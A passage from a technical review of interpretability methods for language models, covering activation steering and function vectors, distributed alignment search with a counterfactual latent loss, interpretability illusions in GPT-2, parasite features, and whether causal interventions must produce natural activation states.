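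The third step affects what an edit should be compared with. Suppose education influences work experience in the causal model for CVs. Changing education then also changes experience, and the new text reflects both changes. A subspace patch that changes only education would not match this text even if it worked perfectly. To test such a patch, the researcher needs a text in which experience stays fixed.

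These datasets can also reveal when an edit affects the output more than the corresponding change in the text does. Toker and colleagues found that some language models, including GPT-4o, barely changed their predictions when the text changed a demographic concept. If an edit along a "race" direction changed such a model's assessment of a CV, it would show that the edit can control the output, but changing race in the text would not have the same effect. Comparing the outputs would reveal this difference, whereas the edit's success rate alone would make it look as if the model relied on race.

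### Editing a state that later steps use

A matched state is most informative when the researcher knows what the model should do next with the new value. Shih, Winnicki and Darve create such a case in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to read a list of moves and write the state after each one. A state has a visible part, which depends only on which moves have occurred, and a hidden bit, which also depends on their order. The experiment uses two sets of rules for updating the hidden bit, taken from the mathematical groups $Q_8$ and $D_8$.

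The edit flips the hidden bit inside the model but leaves the written token unchanged. At layer 12, on the token that states the current hidden bit, it adds

$$\tilde h = h_b + \Pi_U(\mu_{\tilde s} - \mu_s)$$

Here $\mu_s$ and $\mu_{\tilde s}$ are the average activations for the original state $s$ and the intended state $\tilde s$. The projection $\Pi_U$ keeps only the part of their difference in the register, a 16-dimensional subspace of the 3,584-dimensional activation space. The edit is therefore roughly as large as the natural difference within that subspace. If the model uses the register as its record of the current state, it should apply the next move to $\tilde s$, although the visible text still shows $s$.

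| Share of cases in which | $Q_8$ | $D_8$ |
|---|---|---|
| The next hidden bit follows from the edited state | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| The same, after an edit in a random or perpendicular subspace | About 0.02 | About 0.02 |
| The next hidden bit follows from the edited state, in a trace the model wrote itself | 0.66 | 0.90 |
| The final answer follows from the edited state, in a trace the model wrote itself | 0.72 | 0.85 |

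The controls scored 0.02 because the model almost always continued from the original state after those edits. Guessing would give about 0.5. The last two rows cover only traces that were correct up to the edit (46 per cent of traces for $Q_8$ and 77 per cent for $D_8$).

An edit could also produce these results by pushing the model towards a particular next token. The move-swap test, one of two further tests that address this, keeps the edited state the same and changes the next move. The model gave the answer that fits the actual move more often than the answer that fits the alternative move, by 57 percentage points for $Q_8$ and 68 for $D_8$. An edit that supplied a fixed answer could not produce this difference.

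In the conflicting-continuation test, Shih and colleagues inserted an activation from another run in which the intended state actually occurred. The next move in that run differed from the one in the current run and led to a different hidden bit. If the activation also encoded the original run's next step, the model would reproduce that run's bit. Instead, the model followed the current move in 80 per cent of cases for $Q_8$ and 90 per cent for $D_8$, and followed the original run's continuation in the rest.

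This last test also compared the edit directly with a natural state. A single real occurrence of the intended state worked as well as the edit built from averages, so the effect does not depend on an artificial average. The main results also held in Mistral-7B, where the next hidden bit followed from the edited state in 93 and 94 per cent of cases.

The model learned this register through training. Without fine-tuning, or after fine-tuning only on final answers, the same edit left the next hidden bit at chance. The experiment is an example of good evidence for a variable, but it doesn't measure how often ordinary language models store variables this way.

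The model can compute its answer from the register, but it may normally use other information too. For $Q_8$, blocking one attention connection at layer 22 removed 94 per cent of the edit's effect. For $D_8$, blocking four connections removed 69 per cent. Shih and colleagues report that the model's ordinary, unedited predictions stayed intact when they blocked these connections, which they require as a sign that the ablation did no general damage. This result also suggests that the unedited model has another way to work out the next state, perhaps from the rest of the trace.

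### Function vectors without a matching natural state

Shih and colleagues next applied function vectors to the same $Q_8$ task. At its best strength, a function vector produced the intended next state on 64 per cent of new examples, not far below the 80 per cent for register edits. But it changed the model's internal state quite differently. The function vector's change was 2.19 times as long as the register edit's, its median cosine with the register edit was 0.25, and at most 13 per cent of its squared length lay in the register's subspace. Later layers might still convert this change into the register's value, or it might act on another copy of the state.

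They also used one ordinary word task per model for a comparison outside this artificial task. Qwen2.5-7B had to turn present-tense verbs into the past tense, and Llama 3.1 8B had to translate English words into Spanish. Each prompt gives ten examples and a new word. In the source run, the examples are correct. In the base run, the same answers are shuffled, so *dog* might be paired with the Spanish for *cat*. The source run's activation at the last token is therefore the matched natural state for an edit that should make the model perform the task.

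Each edit's score is its average gain in the log-probability of the correct answer relative to a wrong one, divided by the gain from a reference edit. The reference edit replaces the last token's activation with its value from the source run at the edited layer and every later layer. Its gain was 4.41 nats in Qwen and 2.64 nats in Llama.

| Edit at the last token | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Natural state at the edited and all later layers (reference) | 1 | 1 |
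| Natural state at the edited layer only | 0.014 | −0.015 |
| Function vector at full strength | 0.544 | 0.824 |
| Function vector at the natural size | 0.007 | 0.017 |
| The prompt's own natural difference, enlarged | 0.612 | −0.101 |
| Average natural difference from other prompts, enlarged | 0.613 | 0.085 |
| Function vector for a different task, equal length | 0.665 | −0.028 |
| Random direction, equal length | 0.175 | −0.316 |

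At full strength, the function vectors were 77 times as long as the median natural change in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama. They produced about half of the reference effect in Qwen and about four-fifths in Llama. When scaled down to the natural size, they had almost no effect, and the matched natural state also had almost none.

In Llama, only the intended function vector clearly raised the correct answer, so length alone does not explain its effect. In Qwen, three other structured directions of the same length, including the translation vector, did at least as well, so the effect in Qwen is weak evidence of anything specific to the past tense.

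#### What the failed transplant rules out

These results refute the explanation that the function vector works by recreating the model's natural state at that layer and position. If it did, copying that state should have worked too. The vector still clearly controls the output, and the results leave open whether the model has a natural task state somewhere else.

A natural state can be necessary for a task and still have no effect when transplanted alone. The information may be spread across several positions, so the last token's activation contains only part of it. Later layers also still attend to the shuffled examples at earlier positions and can overwrite what the patch supplied. Copying only the last position in the agreement example has the same problem.

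Another likely explanation is that the matched state has no effect because the task information has not yet reached the last token. Shih and colleagues added the function vectors after block 7 in Qwen and block 8 in Llama, but they built the vectors from the outputs of attention heads in later layers. These are layers 16 to 18 in Qwen and layer 13 in Llama, if their list of heads uses the usual order of layer and head. In a natural run, those heads have not yet produced their outputs at block 7 or 8.

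In another experiment that fits this explanation, they added the vector as usual, then subtracted it at a later layer. Its task-specific effect disappeared unless they waited until blocks 22 to 24 in Qwen or 18 to 25 in Llama to subtract it. The vector seems to remain in the residual stream, mostly unused, until it reaches layers after the heads that normally write it. Patching the natural state at each layer would show whether that state becomes effective at a similar depth.

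The timing also affects the ratios of 77 and 26, since natural differences at the last token may be much larger after those heads have acted. The steering would still be strong relative to the heads' average output, since it used 15 and 10 times that amount.

The reference edit cannot show where the information is naturally located. It includes the last layer, where the model uses the last token's activation to predict the first token of the answer. Copying that activation reproduces the source run's prediction for that token, wherever in the network the task information came from. The reference is a good scale for the other effects, but it is not evidence that the task state develops gradually at this position.

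Shih and colleagues also varied the context instead of the strength. They assigned the correct answer to either of two arbitrary labels, and the unedited models mostly followed the assignment (93 per cent of pairs in Qwen and 70 per cent in Llama). A vector that meant "give the correct answer" should favour whichever label the prompt made correct, but the part of the effect that depended on the assignment favoured the incorrect label in both models (−0.315 and −0.250). This rules out a general "correct answer" signal, although a vector could represent Spanish words without containing one.

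The main comparisons all use one task, one layer and one steering strength per model, with 64 test prompts each. Shih and colleagues chose these settings because steering worked well there, so the results describe how steering can work when it succeeds, but not how often it works this way. The two cases also differ in task, layer and strength, so the contrast in specificity may not be due to the difference between Qwen and Llama.

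### Training an alignment towards matched natural states

Researchers can also use matched states while searching for a subspace. DAS normally learns which subspace to swap from the model's outputs alone. Grant and colleagues add the counterfactual latent loss, which penalises distance from a matched natural state. Suppose a swap should leave the edited activation with value $u$ for one variable and $w$ for another. The target is the average of $m$ natural activations $x_i$ that have both values:

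$$h^* = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} x_i$$

The loss combines squared distance with cosine similarity, and training adds it to the usual DAS loss with a weight $\lambda$:

$$L_{\text{CL}} = \frac12\|\tilde h - h^*\|^2 - \frac12\,\frac{\tilde h \cdot h^*}{\|\tilde h\|\,\|h^*\|}, \qquad L = L_{\text{DAS}} + \lambda L_{\text{CL}}$$

The two parts of the loss have very different scales. The cosine part lies between −0.5 and 0.5, while the other part is about 2,048 for a typical natural activation with 4,096 independent dimensions of variance 1. A weight that works well in one model may therefore be far too large or small in another, and the cosine part may have little effect.

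The target also has to match the base run in everything the edit should preserve. If the edited state is (1, 2) but the average plural activation is (1, 3.5), the distance part is $\tfrac12 \times 1.5^2 = 1.125$, even though the edit is correct. Training would then reward an alignment that also moves the second coordinate.

A modified version avoids this by measuring the loss separately within each variable's subspace and ignoring the rest of the activation. In the example, this makes the penalty for the number coordinate as low as it can be. But the modified loss can miss a mismatch between the variable and the rest of the state. In the cancelling-weights network, patching $h_2$ gives $[1, 3, 1, 1]$, whose second coordinate exactly matches that of the source state $[3, 3, -1, -1]$. The distance part of the loss over the full state is 6, mostly because $h_3$ and $h_4$ still have the base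 run's values, but also because $h_1$ no longer equals $h_2$. The modified loss would therefore not penalize a patch that changes the decision by breaking a natural correlation.

#### Results in a synthetic task and a language model

Grant and colleagues used this modified loss in the synthetic ten-class task described earlier, where it cut the earth mover's distance (EMD) from 0.032 to 0.007 and left IIA at about 0.999. Each artificial activation in that task has two dimensions that determine the class and 16 dimensions of noise.

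This loss does not use the network's outputs, yet swaps using the alignment trained on it alone produced the right outputs almost every time. That is stronger evidence than high IIA after training for IIA, because the loss did not reward forcing an output by an unnatural route. However, the training used accurate labels for both variables, and the researchers knew in advance that two variables determined the class.

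Grant and colleagues also added the original version of the loss to Boundless DAS in a Llama-based language model with 7 billion parameters. The task used continuous values, so few inputs in its dataset had the exact combination needed for a matched state, and they generated a suitable token sequence for each swap. With a small weight on this loss, EMD fell while IIA stayed the same or perhaps rose slightly, as shown in a plot without printed values. They tested only one task in one model and did not test new kinds of input.

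They tested transfer only in the synthetic setting. They split eight of the classes into two groups, one with classes close together and one with classes further apart, and used a separate network for each. They then tested whether an alignment learned on one group worked on the other. The counterfactual latent loss gave better transfer than training on outputs alone. The regression mentioned earlier, linking higher EMD to poorer transfer, comes from this setting. It has an $R^2$ of 0.73 and a slope of −0.34 (95 per cent confidence interval −0.42 to −0.26).

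The slope is modest, since an increase in EMD of 0.025, the size of the fall from 0.032 to 0.007, would correspond to a loss of less than one percentage point in IIA. The regression's errors are also far from normally distributed, with a skew of −2.2 and a kurtosis of 10.7 (a normal distribution has 0 and 3). A few alignments must therefore have performed much worse than the line predicts, and the confidence interval may be too narrow.

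The description of the synthetic data contains an error that makes the experiment hard to reproduce. It gives the two relevant dimensions a variance of 0.01 each and a covariance of 0.2, but the covariance of two such variables cannot exceed 0.01, so the actual data must have followed some other rule. The strength of the correlation determines how often a swap combines values that do not occur together naturally.

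## Subspace edits that produce the right output through a pathway the model does not use

DAS keeps a direction if swapping it between runs changes the output as predicted. A direction can meet this requirement by combining two unrelated parts, one that differs between the inputs and another that changes the output. The patch then has the intended effect, but through a pathway the model does not otherwise use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, found such directions in language models and called this an interpretability illusion.

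### How one direction can join two unrelated ones

A subspace patch along a direction $u$ replaces the base run's coefficient, $c_b = u \cdot h_b$, with the source run's, $c_s = u \cdot h_s$:

$$\tilde h = h_b + (c_s - c_b)\,u$$

The edit changes the activation along the whole of $u$, by an amount that depends on how much the two runs differ along $u$. One component of $u$ can account for that difference while another component affects the output.

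Suppose an activation has two coordinates. The first is −1 or 1 depending on the input, but later layers ignore it, so it is causally disconnected. The second is a dormant direction: it is always 0 on natural inputs, but raising it would change the output. The base state is (−1, 0), the source state is (1, 0), and $u = (1, 1)/\sqrt2$. The coefficients are then $-1/\sqrt2$ and $1/\sqrt2$, so

$$\tilde h = (-1, 0) + \sqrt2 \cdot \frac{(1, 1)}{\sqrt2} = (0, 1)$$

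The patch has switched on the dormant coordinate. Patching either coordinate alone would not change the output, because the first does not affect it and the second has the same value in both runs.

If $u$ lies at an angle $\alpha$ to the first coordinate, the dormant coordinate moves by $2\cos\alpha\sin\alpha$. This shift is largest at 45 degrees, so a search for the strongest effect should tend to find a $u$ that mixes the two directions roughly equally.

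Makelov and colleagues give an example of a small linear network that has both such a pair and a pathway it actually uses. An input $x$ produces the hidden state $(x, 0, x)$, and the output is $2h_2 + h_3$, which equals $x$. The table shows patches from $x = 1$ into $x = -1$. The last column gives the patched state's distance from the line that contains all natural states.

| Direction patched | Edited state | Output | Distance from natural states |
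|---|---|---|---|
| First coordinate (disconnected) | (1, 0, −1) | −1 | 1.41 |
| Second coordinate (dormant) | (−1, 0, −1) | −1 | 0 |
| Third coordinate (genuine route) | (−1, 0, 1) | 1 | 1.41 |
| $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt2$ | (0, 1, −1) | 1 | 1.22 |

The last two patches both give the output that $x = 1$ would give. The genuine patch produces a state further from the natural states than the illusory one does, because it leaves the first coordinate at its old value. This mismatch does not affect the output, since nothing reads the first coordinate. Ranking the two patches by distance from natural states would therefore wrongly favor the illusory one.

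### The illusion in GPT-2 small

Transformer MLPs have many disconnected directions, along which changes to the activations do not affect the MLP's output. In GPT-2 small, each MLP computes 3,072 neuron activations, and an output matrix maps them to the 768 numbers that the MLP adds to the residual stream. The matrix's null space therefore has at least 2,304 dimensions. The remaining dimensions form its row space.

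Makelov and colleagues tested the layer-8 MLP on the indirect-object task. They paired prompts such as "Then, Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to" with the same text but the first two names swapped. The S-Inhibition Heads in layers 7 and 8 guide the Name Movers in layers 9 to 11 by signalling whether the repeated name came first or second. The layer-8 MLP lies between the two groups, but earlier research had found that it contributes little to the task.

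DAS searched for a direction that carries the position signal in this MLP, and another in the residual stream after layer 8. A successful patch should make the model choose the repeated name. The table gives the average fall in the logit difference between the two names, as a percentage of its original value. At 100 per cent the model no longer prefers the correct name, and above that it tends to prefer the wrong one.

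| Patch at the last token | Fall in logit difference | Wrong name predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| DAS direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Its row-space part only | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Its null-space part only | 0% | 0.0% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| DAS direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The part of it that Name Movers read | 127.5% | 63.1% |

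Copying the whole MLP activation slightly strengthened the model's preference for the correct answer, but copying a single direction within it removed almost half of that preference. Removing the direction's null-space part eliminated most of this effect, although that part has no effect by itself. The direction's two parts had lengths of about 0.65 and 0.75, close to the equal mixture that the calculation predicts. On natural inputs, the MLP's output barely depended on the order of the names, but the patch made it depend strongly on that order.

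The patch rarely changed the predicted name. Makelov and colleagues still consider the effect large for a single component, because four heads write the position signal and three others do most of the reading.

The direction in the residual stream passed the same tests. It had a cosine of 0.78 with the direction to which the Name Movers' attention is most sensitive, and the S-Inhibition Heads were the only heads whose output along it differed with the order of the names. DAS can therefore find genuine variables, and Makelov and colleagues recommend applying it to bottlenecks such as the residual stream. A small doubt remains because patching this single direction had a larger effect than patching in the source run's entire residual stream, so training for a strong effect may have produced a larger signal than the model itself uses.

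#### Random weights, larger subspaces and facts

The MLP's own computation did not matter. Makelov and colleagues built an MLP with random weights, trained DAS on its activations, and added the change that the patch caused in its output to the output of the real MLP. The resulting direction reduced the logit difference more than the original direction had. The illusion seems to need only an MLP between two components that communicate through the residual stream. Even with random weights, the MLP's neurons reflect the signal, and its output matrix can write in the direction that the later component reads.

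Larger subspaces gave similar results. Patching a 100-dimensional subspace of the MLP reduced the logit difference by 62 per cent. The reduction fell to 17 per cent when the researchers split each direction into a null-space part and a row-space part and patched all 200 parts. Patching both parts copies natural values for each, so variation in one can no longer move the other.

The illusion also appeared in factual recall, in tests using 40 pairs of facts in GPT-2 XL. Patching one direction in an MLP could make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The effect disappeared when the null-space part of the direction was removed or the whole MLP activation was patched.

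This also matters for permanent edits to a model's weights. ROME, the fact-editing method of Meng and colleagues, adds a simple correction to an MLP's output matrix. Makelov and colleagues show that in layers 20 to 35, an activation edit along one direction closely approximates a ROME edit. Without its null-space part, the activation edit barely raised the probability of the new answer. This could explain an earlier finding that ROME works even in layers that do not seem to store the fact. Successfully editing a fact in a layer is therefore poor evidence that the model stores it there.

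### Objections to calling it an illusion

Makelov and colleagues concede that their result can be described another way. In the two-coordinate example, a natural state $(x, 0)$ is also the sum of equal amounts of $(1, 1)/\sqrt2$ and $(1, -1)/\sqrt2$. The components along both directions vary with the input and affect the output, but their effects cancel. The MLP might therefore contain two real signals that cancel, as in the cancelling-weights network, and the patch would have changed only one of them.

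They consider this less likely because the direction exists even with random weights, and because strong signals that cancel almost exactly are probably rare. It would also be surprising if every MLP between two communicating components contained a pair of such signals. Under either description, the MLP makes almost no net contribution to the position signal on natural inputs, so it would be wrong to claim that the model relies on this MLP to pass on the signal.

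Wu, Geiger and colleagues published a reply in 2024. According to Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, the reply argues that using a null-space does not in itself make an edit unfaithful, since a faithful representation need not be perpendicular to the null-space of later weights. The reasoning can be set out in steps:

1. A network may write a variable along one direction and read it along another.
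2. The direction it writes along then usually has a part that the reading weights ignore.
3. A correct patch of the variable changes this part as well.
4. A null-space part is therefore no proof that a patch is unfaithful.

For example, suppose the natural states are $(x, x)$ and later layers read only the second coordinate. Patching along $(1, 1)/\sqrt2$ from $x = 1$ into $x = -1$ gives $(1, 1)$, which is the source state. The direction and the reading weights are the same as in the illusory example, so half of the direction's squared length again lies in the null-space. Only the natural states differ. A researcher who examines only the direction and the weights may therefore be unable to tell a genuine variable spread over several coordinates from an illusory one.

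The two cases differ once the null-space part is removed. Patching only the second coordinate gives (−1, 1) in the genuine case, which still changes the output, but leaves the illusory case unchanged. The reply's argument is therefore a good objection to rejecting a direction because it has a null-space part, but a weaker one to the evidence from GPT-2 small, where removing that part cut the effect from 46.7 to 13.5 per cent.

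#### Where a component begins and ends

The result of the removal test depends on which coordinates count as one component. In the three-coordinate network, suppose the first two coordinates belong to an MLP and the third bypasses it. Removing the illusory direction's null-space part then leaves only the dormant coordinate, and patching that does nothing, so the direction fails the test. If all three coordinates belong to one component, removing the null-space part leaves the row-space direction $(0, 2, 1)/\sqrt5$. Patching along it changes the output from −1 to 1, so the same illusory direction passes.

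Makelov and colleagues make a related point by rotating this network's coordinates. In the new coordinates, the illusory direction carries the whole signal from input to output, and the supposedly genuine direction becomes a mixture of a disconnected and a dormant direction. They defend the original coordinates by arguing that attention heads and MLPs seem to do different kinds of work in real models, so explanations that mix them would be less principled. They also admit that it is hard to define the true mechanism, which is needed to judge whether an explanation is illusory.

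The exchange shows that an edit with a null-space part is not necessarily unfaithful, and that a strong effect on the output is not enough to prove an edit faithful. It does not settle whether component boundaries should decide between competing descriptions. The two sides also overlapped, since Atticus Geiger, who led the work that introduced DAS, is an author of both the reply and the conference version of the illusion paper.

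### Non-linear maps that fit any algorithm

DAS normally uses rotations, which can find a variable only if the network stores it in a linear subspace. Networks may also store variables in other ways, so some researchers use more flexible maps. But a flexible map may itself supply the structure they hope to find in the network. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder, Hofmann and Pimentel, 2025) showed that if the map can be any non-linear one-to-one function, it can align any network with any algorithm.

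A simplified construction shows why. In it, every input produces a different activation, and the unedited model already gives the algorithm's answers. The map converts each activation into the value of the supposed variable and a code that identifies the input. Swapping the variable between two inputs with different values then combines one input's value with the other input's code.

No input produces this combination, so the researcher can choose an inverse map that sends it to any unused state from which the model gives the predicted answer. If there are enough such states, doing this for every pair gives an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 100 per cent, even if the model never uses the variable.

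The map in this construction is a lookup table of the required answers. A map trained on a limited sample would also have to work on new pairs, which is harder. But if the map is unrestricted, perfect accuracy would not be evidence about the network's algorithm.

### Gender that appears to control verb number

Sutter and colleagues show that linear maps can also fit relations that the model does not use. They call the result a parasite feature. It combines a discriminative direction, which separates two groups of inputs, with a causally unrelated steering direction, which changes the output.

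Their thought experiment uses a false grammar rule in which masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones. Under this rule, "The man next to the counter" would continue with "is", and "The woman next to the counter" with "are". A competent model doesn't follow this rule. They then add one neuron to the model, which has an activation of −1 for masculine subjects and +1 for feminine ones, and no outgoing connections. The new model behaves exactly like the old one on every input, but editing its activations along a direction halfway between this neuron and the model's number direction lets the subject's gender change the verb.

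Suppose the first coordinate is the gender neuron and the second is number, from −1 for singular to +1 for plural. "The man" gives (−1, −1) and "the woman" gives (1, −1). Patching from "the woman" into "the man" along $(1, 1)/\sqrt2$ gives (0, 0). This moves number only halfway from singular to plural, so the verb becomes undecided.

A general linear map can do more, because it can read along one direction, $r$, and write along another, $w$:

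$$\tilde h = h_b + (r \cdot h_s - r \cdot h_b)\,w$$

With $r = (1, 0)$ and $w = (1, 1)$, the patch gives (1, 1), and the verb becomes plural. Increasing the second component of $w$ would strengthen the effect.

#### The theorem's three conditions

Sutter and colleagues prove that an invertible linear map can create such a feature under three conditions:

- Steerability: there is a direction along which moving a state past a threshold on either side fixes the output behaviour.
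- Discrimination: there is a direction along which the two groups of inputs lie on opposite sides of a gap.
- Sufficient separation: the two directions are not parallel, and each group is compact enough along the discriminative direction for the map to enlarge the difference between groups without enlarging the differences within a group too much.

The last condition concerns scale. Suppose the two directions are perpendicular, and a difference of 1 along the discriminative direction moves the state by $\lambda$ along the steering direction. If the gender values lie between 0.9 and 1.1 for one group and between −1.1 and −0.9 for the other, values from different groups differ by at least 1.8, and values from the same group differ by at most 0.2. If the number values are −1 and +1 and the thresholds are −0.5 and 0.5, a swap between groups must move the state by more than 1.5, and a swap within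 a group must move it by less than 0.5. Any $\lambda$ between 0.83 and 2.5 meets both requirements.

A second theorem shows that rotations can also create parasite features, but under stricter conditions. They need a wider gap between the groups, because a rotation reads and writes along the same direction and cannot enlarge a difference.

The steerability condition requires one coordinate to determine the output whatever the rest of the activation contains, which nobody can confirm for every state of a large network. The proof also relies on the unedited model already giving the algorithm's answers, since a swap between an input and itself changes nothing. A model that can add meets this requirement, but one asked to follow the false grammar rule does not. Evidence that parasite features occur in trained models therefore has to come from experiments.

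### Parasite features in trained models

Sutter and colleagues used maps only slightly more flexible than those of ordinary DAS. Each map rotates the whole activation and then applies a linear transformation to the first two rotated coordinates. The edit swaps the first transformed coordinate between runs.

For the false grammar rule, they trained maps in Pythia-1B on 400 sentence pairs and tested them on 50 others, editing the last token of the subject. The maps gave subject gender strong control over the verb in many layers, with the largest effect at layer 4. Plain rotations also had some effect but did not align the features consistently.

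They repeated the test in two other models. The table gives the best result from any layer on the log-odds scale used in *CausalGym*.

| Model | Rotation | Rotation and linear map |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 2.53 | 2.46 |
| Qwen2 1.5B | 2.03 | 2.83 |

An effect of 2.5 multiplies the relative odds of the target verb by about 12. In GPT-2 Medium, ordinary DAS did as well as the more flexible map, so using only rotations does not prevent parasite features.

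The second experiment concerned a relation that a researcher might well propose. When Llama 3.1 8B adds 27 and 64, it could compute a carry variable, which records that 7 + 4 exceeds 9 and raises the tens digit by 1. If it does, replacing the variable's value with the one from 18 + 11, which involves no carry, should change the answer from 91 to 81.

An existing benchmark had proposed the carry variable, but rotations had failed to find it, even though the model answers over 99 per cent of such sums correctly. The more flexible map controlled the answer as predicted in many layers and worked best at layer 20. Without further tests, the map would appear to have found the carry variable.

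### Why a distance check can miss a parasite feature

In the GPT-2 small example, the illusory patch switches on a direction that is barely active on natural inputs, so a sensitive enough measure of divergence might detect it. A parasite feature, however, can use a steering direction that is active on natural inputs. For instance, the model represents plural subjects, and a parasite feature can move a singular subject's representation to the same place. Sutter and colleagues point out that the edited state may be one the model naturally reaches, though not from the inputs in the experiment.

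In the numerical example, the patched state for "the man" is (1, 1). "The women next to the counter" also gives (1, 1), so the edited state's distance from natural activations is 0. But gender has no effect on the verb in the unedited model, so passing a distance check doesn't show that an edit used the model's own mechanism.

A narrower comparison can still reveal the problem. If the reference set contains only singular subjects, no natural state in it has a number value of +1. The matched natural state for this swap is the activation for "the woman", (1, −1), which is 2 away from the edited state and corresponds to the verb "is". The opposite swap is also easier to detect, because it moves "the woman" to (−1, −3), outside the natural range of number.

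A researcher can also test the pathway more directly by mapping the output around the natural states, removing the subspace, trying to fit a relation that the model cannot be using, or testing the edit in new contexts.

### Mapping the output around natural states

The landscape diagnostic uses the two coordinates that the linear map transforms:

1. Choose points at regular intervals across the plane formed by the two coordinates.
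2. For each point, pick a random test prompt and move its activation to that point, leaving all other coordinates unchanged.
3. Record how the output changes. For verbs, this is the change in the log-probability of plural forms minus the change for singular ones. For sums, it is the change in the predicted number.
4. Mark where the unedited prompts lie on the same plane.

For a genuine variable, each group of prompts should lie in the region that produces that group's output. Sutter and colleagues found that prompts with singular subjects lay in the region for singular verbs, and prompts with plural subjects in the region for plural verbs, when they tested real subject-verb agreement at layer 2 of Pythia-1B. The edit there had an effect of 4.3.

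The results were different for the false grammar rule and the carry variable. The two groups of prompts were separate along one diagonal, but both lay in a region where the output did not change. The output changed along the other diagonal, so the coordinates that distinguished the inputs did not determine the output.

This pattern also predicts that swapping both coordinates together would place the edited state among the source group's natural states, where the output doesn't change. Swapping only one coordinate moves the state out of that region. In the numerical example, swapping both coordinates turns (−1, −1) into (1, −1), and the verb stays singular. The same contrast appeared in GPT-2 small, where patching a whole MLP removed the effect of patching one direction within it. Swapping a larger subspace that contains the learned direction is therefore a quick first test, and it works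 for subspaces that are too large to plot.

The diagnostic is less informative for the false grammar task than for the addition task. All the subjects in the grammar task were singular, so both groups were bound to lie in the singular region. For the addition task, the model's correct answers do depend on the carry. The diagnostic also relies on judging a plot by eye, with no numerical threshold for calling a feature parasitic.

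### Removing the subspace

If the model uses a subspace, removing it should harm the model's performance. Sutter and colleagues removed the two carry dimensions from the residual stream at layer 20 of Llama 3.1 8B. Accuracy on two-digit addition fell from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent. Removing a random two-dimensional subspace instead left accuracy at 99.12 ± 0.13 per cent over ten trials.

The drop is small, about 3 more errors per 1,000 sums, but 98.8 is below the range for random subspaces. The paper doesn't state what ± 0.13 represents. If it is the standard deviation between trials, the result is about 2.5 standard deviations below the average, so the subspace may play some small part in addition. If it is the standard error of the average, individual trials varied by about 0.4 points, and the drop is within that variation.

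The result is good evidence that the model can add almost normally without these dimensions at this layer, but it does not rule out that the model uses a carry variable elsewhere. The model might have used the carry before layer 20, leaving behind a direction that still records it but no longer affects the output. Sutter and colleagues mention that the model could also represent the carry non-linearly. They also acknowledge that self-repair could hide the loss of a component the model does use, so a small drop in performance alone cannot prove that the subspace is irrelevant.

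The removal test can't be applied to the false grammar rule because the model doesn't follow that rule. The test is most useful when the model performs the task well and the proposed variable should be essential to the task.

### Unrelated relations and held-out contexts

The strongest evidence against the carry result is that the same kind of map also fits false rules of arithmetic, in which the carry variable changes the answer by a number from 1 to 9 instead of by 10. A model that adds correctly does not need a rule that changes the answer by 3 whenever the ones digits carry, but the maps fitted every one of these rules with at least 96.6 per cent accuracy. Success with the true rule is therefore weak evidence that the model uses a carry variable at this layer.

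False rules can also provide a baseline for other experiments. A researcher who finds an IIA of 97 per cent for a proposed variable can train the same kind of map, with the same amount of data, on several rules that there is no reason to think the model uses. If these also reach 97 per cent, the original score shows only that the map is flexible. Much lower scores on the false rules would be better evidence for the proposed variable, provided the false rules are about as easy to fit. *CausalGym* made a similar adjustment by subtracting a measure of each method's ability to force arbitrary outputs.

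Testing on held-out examples can detect overfitting but may miss parasite features. The test set for GPT-2 small had new names, objects, places and sentence templates, and the illusory direction still worked. Sutter and colleagues found something similar in Llama 3.1 8B, using sentences such as "The concert was impressive and rewarding". They trained a map so that the topic of the sentence, entertainment or food, controlled whether the model called its sentiment positive or negative. On nouns and adjectives that the map had never seen, the swap made the target label 37 times as probable relative to the other label. The new vocabulary did not expose the problem because the topic and sentiment directions both generalise to unseen words.

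Held-out contexts are more informative when the proposed mechanism and the parasite feature predict different results. For the carry variable, a researcher could ask the model to write a sum and then use the answer in a second calculation, as in the tests where later steps had to follow an edited state. The researcher could also apply the map, without retraining it, to three-digit sums, where a carry from the ones digits can cause another from the tens digits. However, the sum 1 + 199 would not distinguish the two explanations, because both predict that the edit changes the answer from 200 to 190. Removing the first carry should also remove the second, which gives 190 if the remaining digits are added normally, and a direction that merely lowers the answer by 10 gives the same result. A better test is a prompt that asks only for the tens digit of 27 + 64. Removing the carry should change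 the answer from 9 to 8, but there is no reason to expect that change from a direction that subtracts 10 from the predicted number.

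## Which causal claims need natural states, with a worked check

A parasite feature can leave an activation in an ordinary state and still mislead, while some unnatural states do no harm. This raises the question of why an edited state should have to be natural at all. The usual reasoning has three premises:

1. The experiment shows how the later layers respond to the edited state.
2. The claim is about how they respond to the states they receive in the unedited model.
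3. The first response is evidence about the second only if the unedited model can reach the edited state.

If all three premises hold, a causal claim about a model requires the edited states to be natural. The first premise only describes the experiment. The second is true of some causal claims but not others. For example, "Adding this vector makes the verb plural" is a claim about the edited model, so it doesn't require the edited state to be natural.

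The third premise is too strong, because an edit within the behavioural null-space can produce an unnatural state that later layers process like a natural one. It is easier to defend the weaker premise that later layers must process the edited state as they would a natural state with the intended value. Reaching a natural state makes this more likely but doesn't guarantee it.

### Whether interventions are unnatural by definition

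One objection is that every intervention is unnatural by definition, so nobody can demand natural ones. The philosopher James Woodward's account of causation doesn't support this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* gives his four conditions for an intervention on $X$ that tests whether $X$ causes $Y$:

- The intervention alone sets $X$, overriding its usual causes.
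- It does not affect $Y$ by a route that bypasses $X$.
- Nothing that causes the intervention affects $Y$ by such a route.
- Causes of $Y$ that are not on the path through $X$ keep their values.

A process that involves no people can meet these conditions, as in a natural experiment. Nor do the conditions require $X$ to take an unusual value. For example, copying an activation from a plural sentence sets $X$ artificially, but to an ordinary value.

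Woodward's account doesn't require natural values either. Any physical process that changed the moon's pull might also affect the tides in some other way. Woodward still accepts that the moon causes the tides, because we can use Newtonian theory to calculate what a change in its pull alone would do. In a neural network, running the remaining layers always computes the effect of an edited state on the output, so a causal claim can be true even if it involves a state that no prompt produces.

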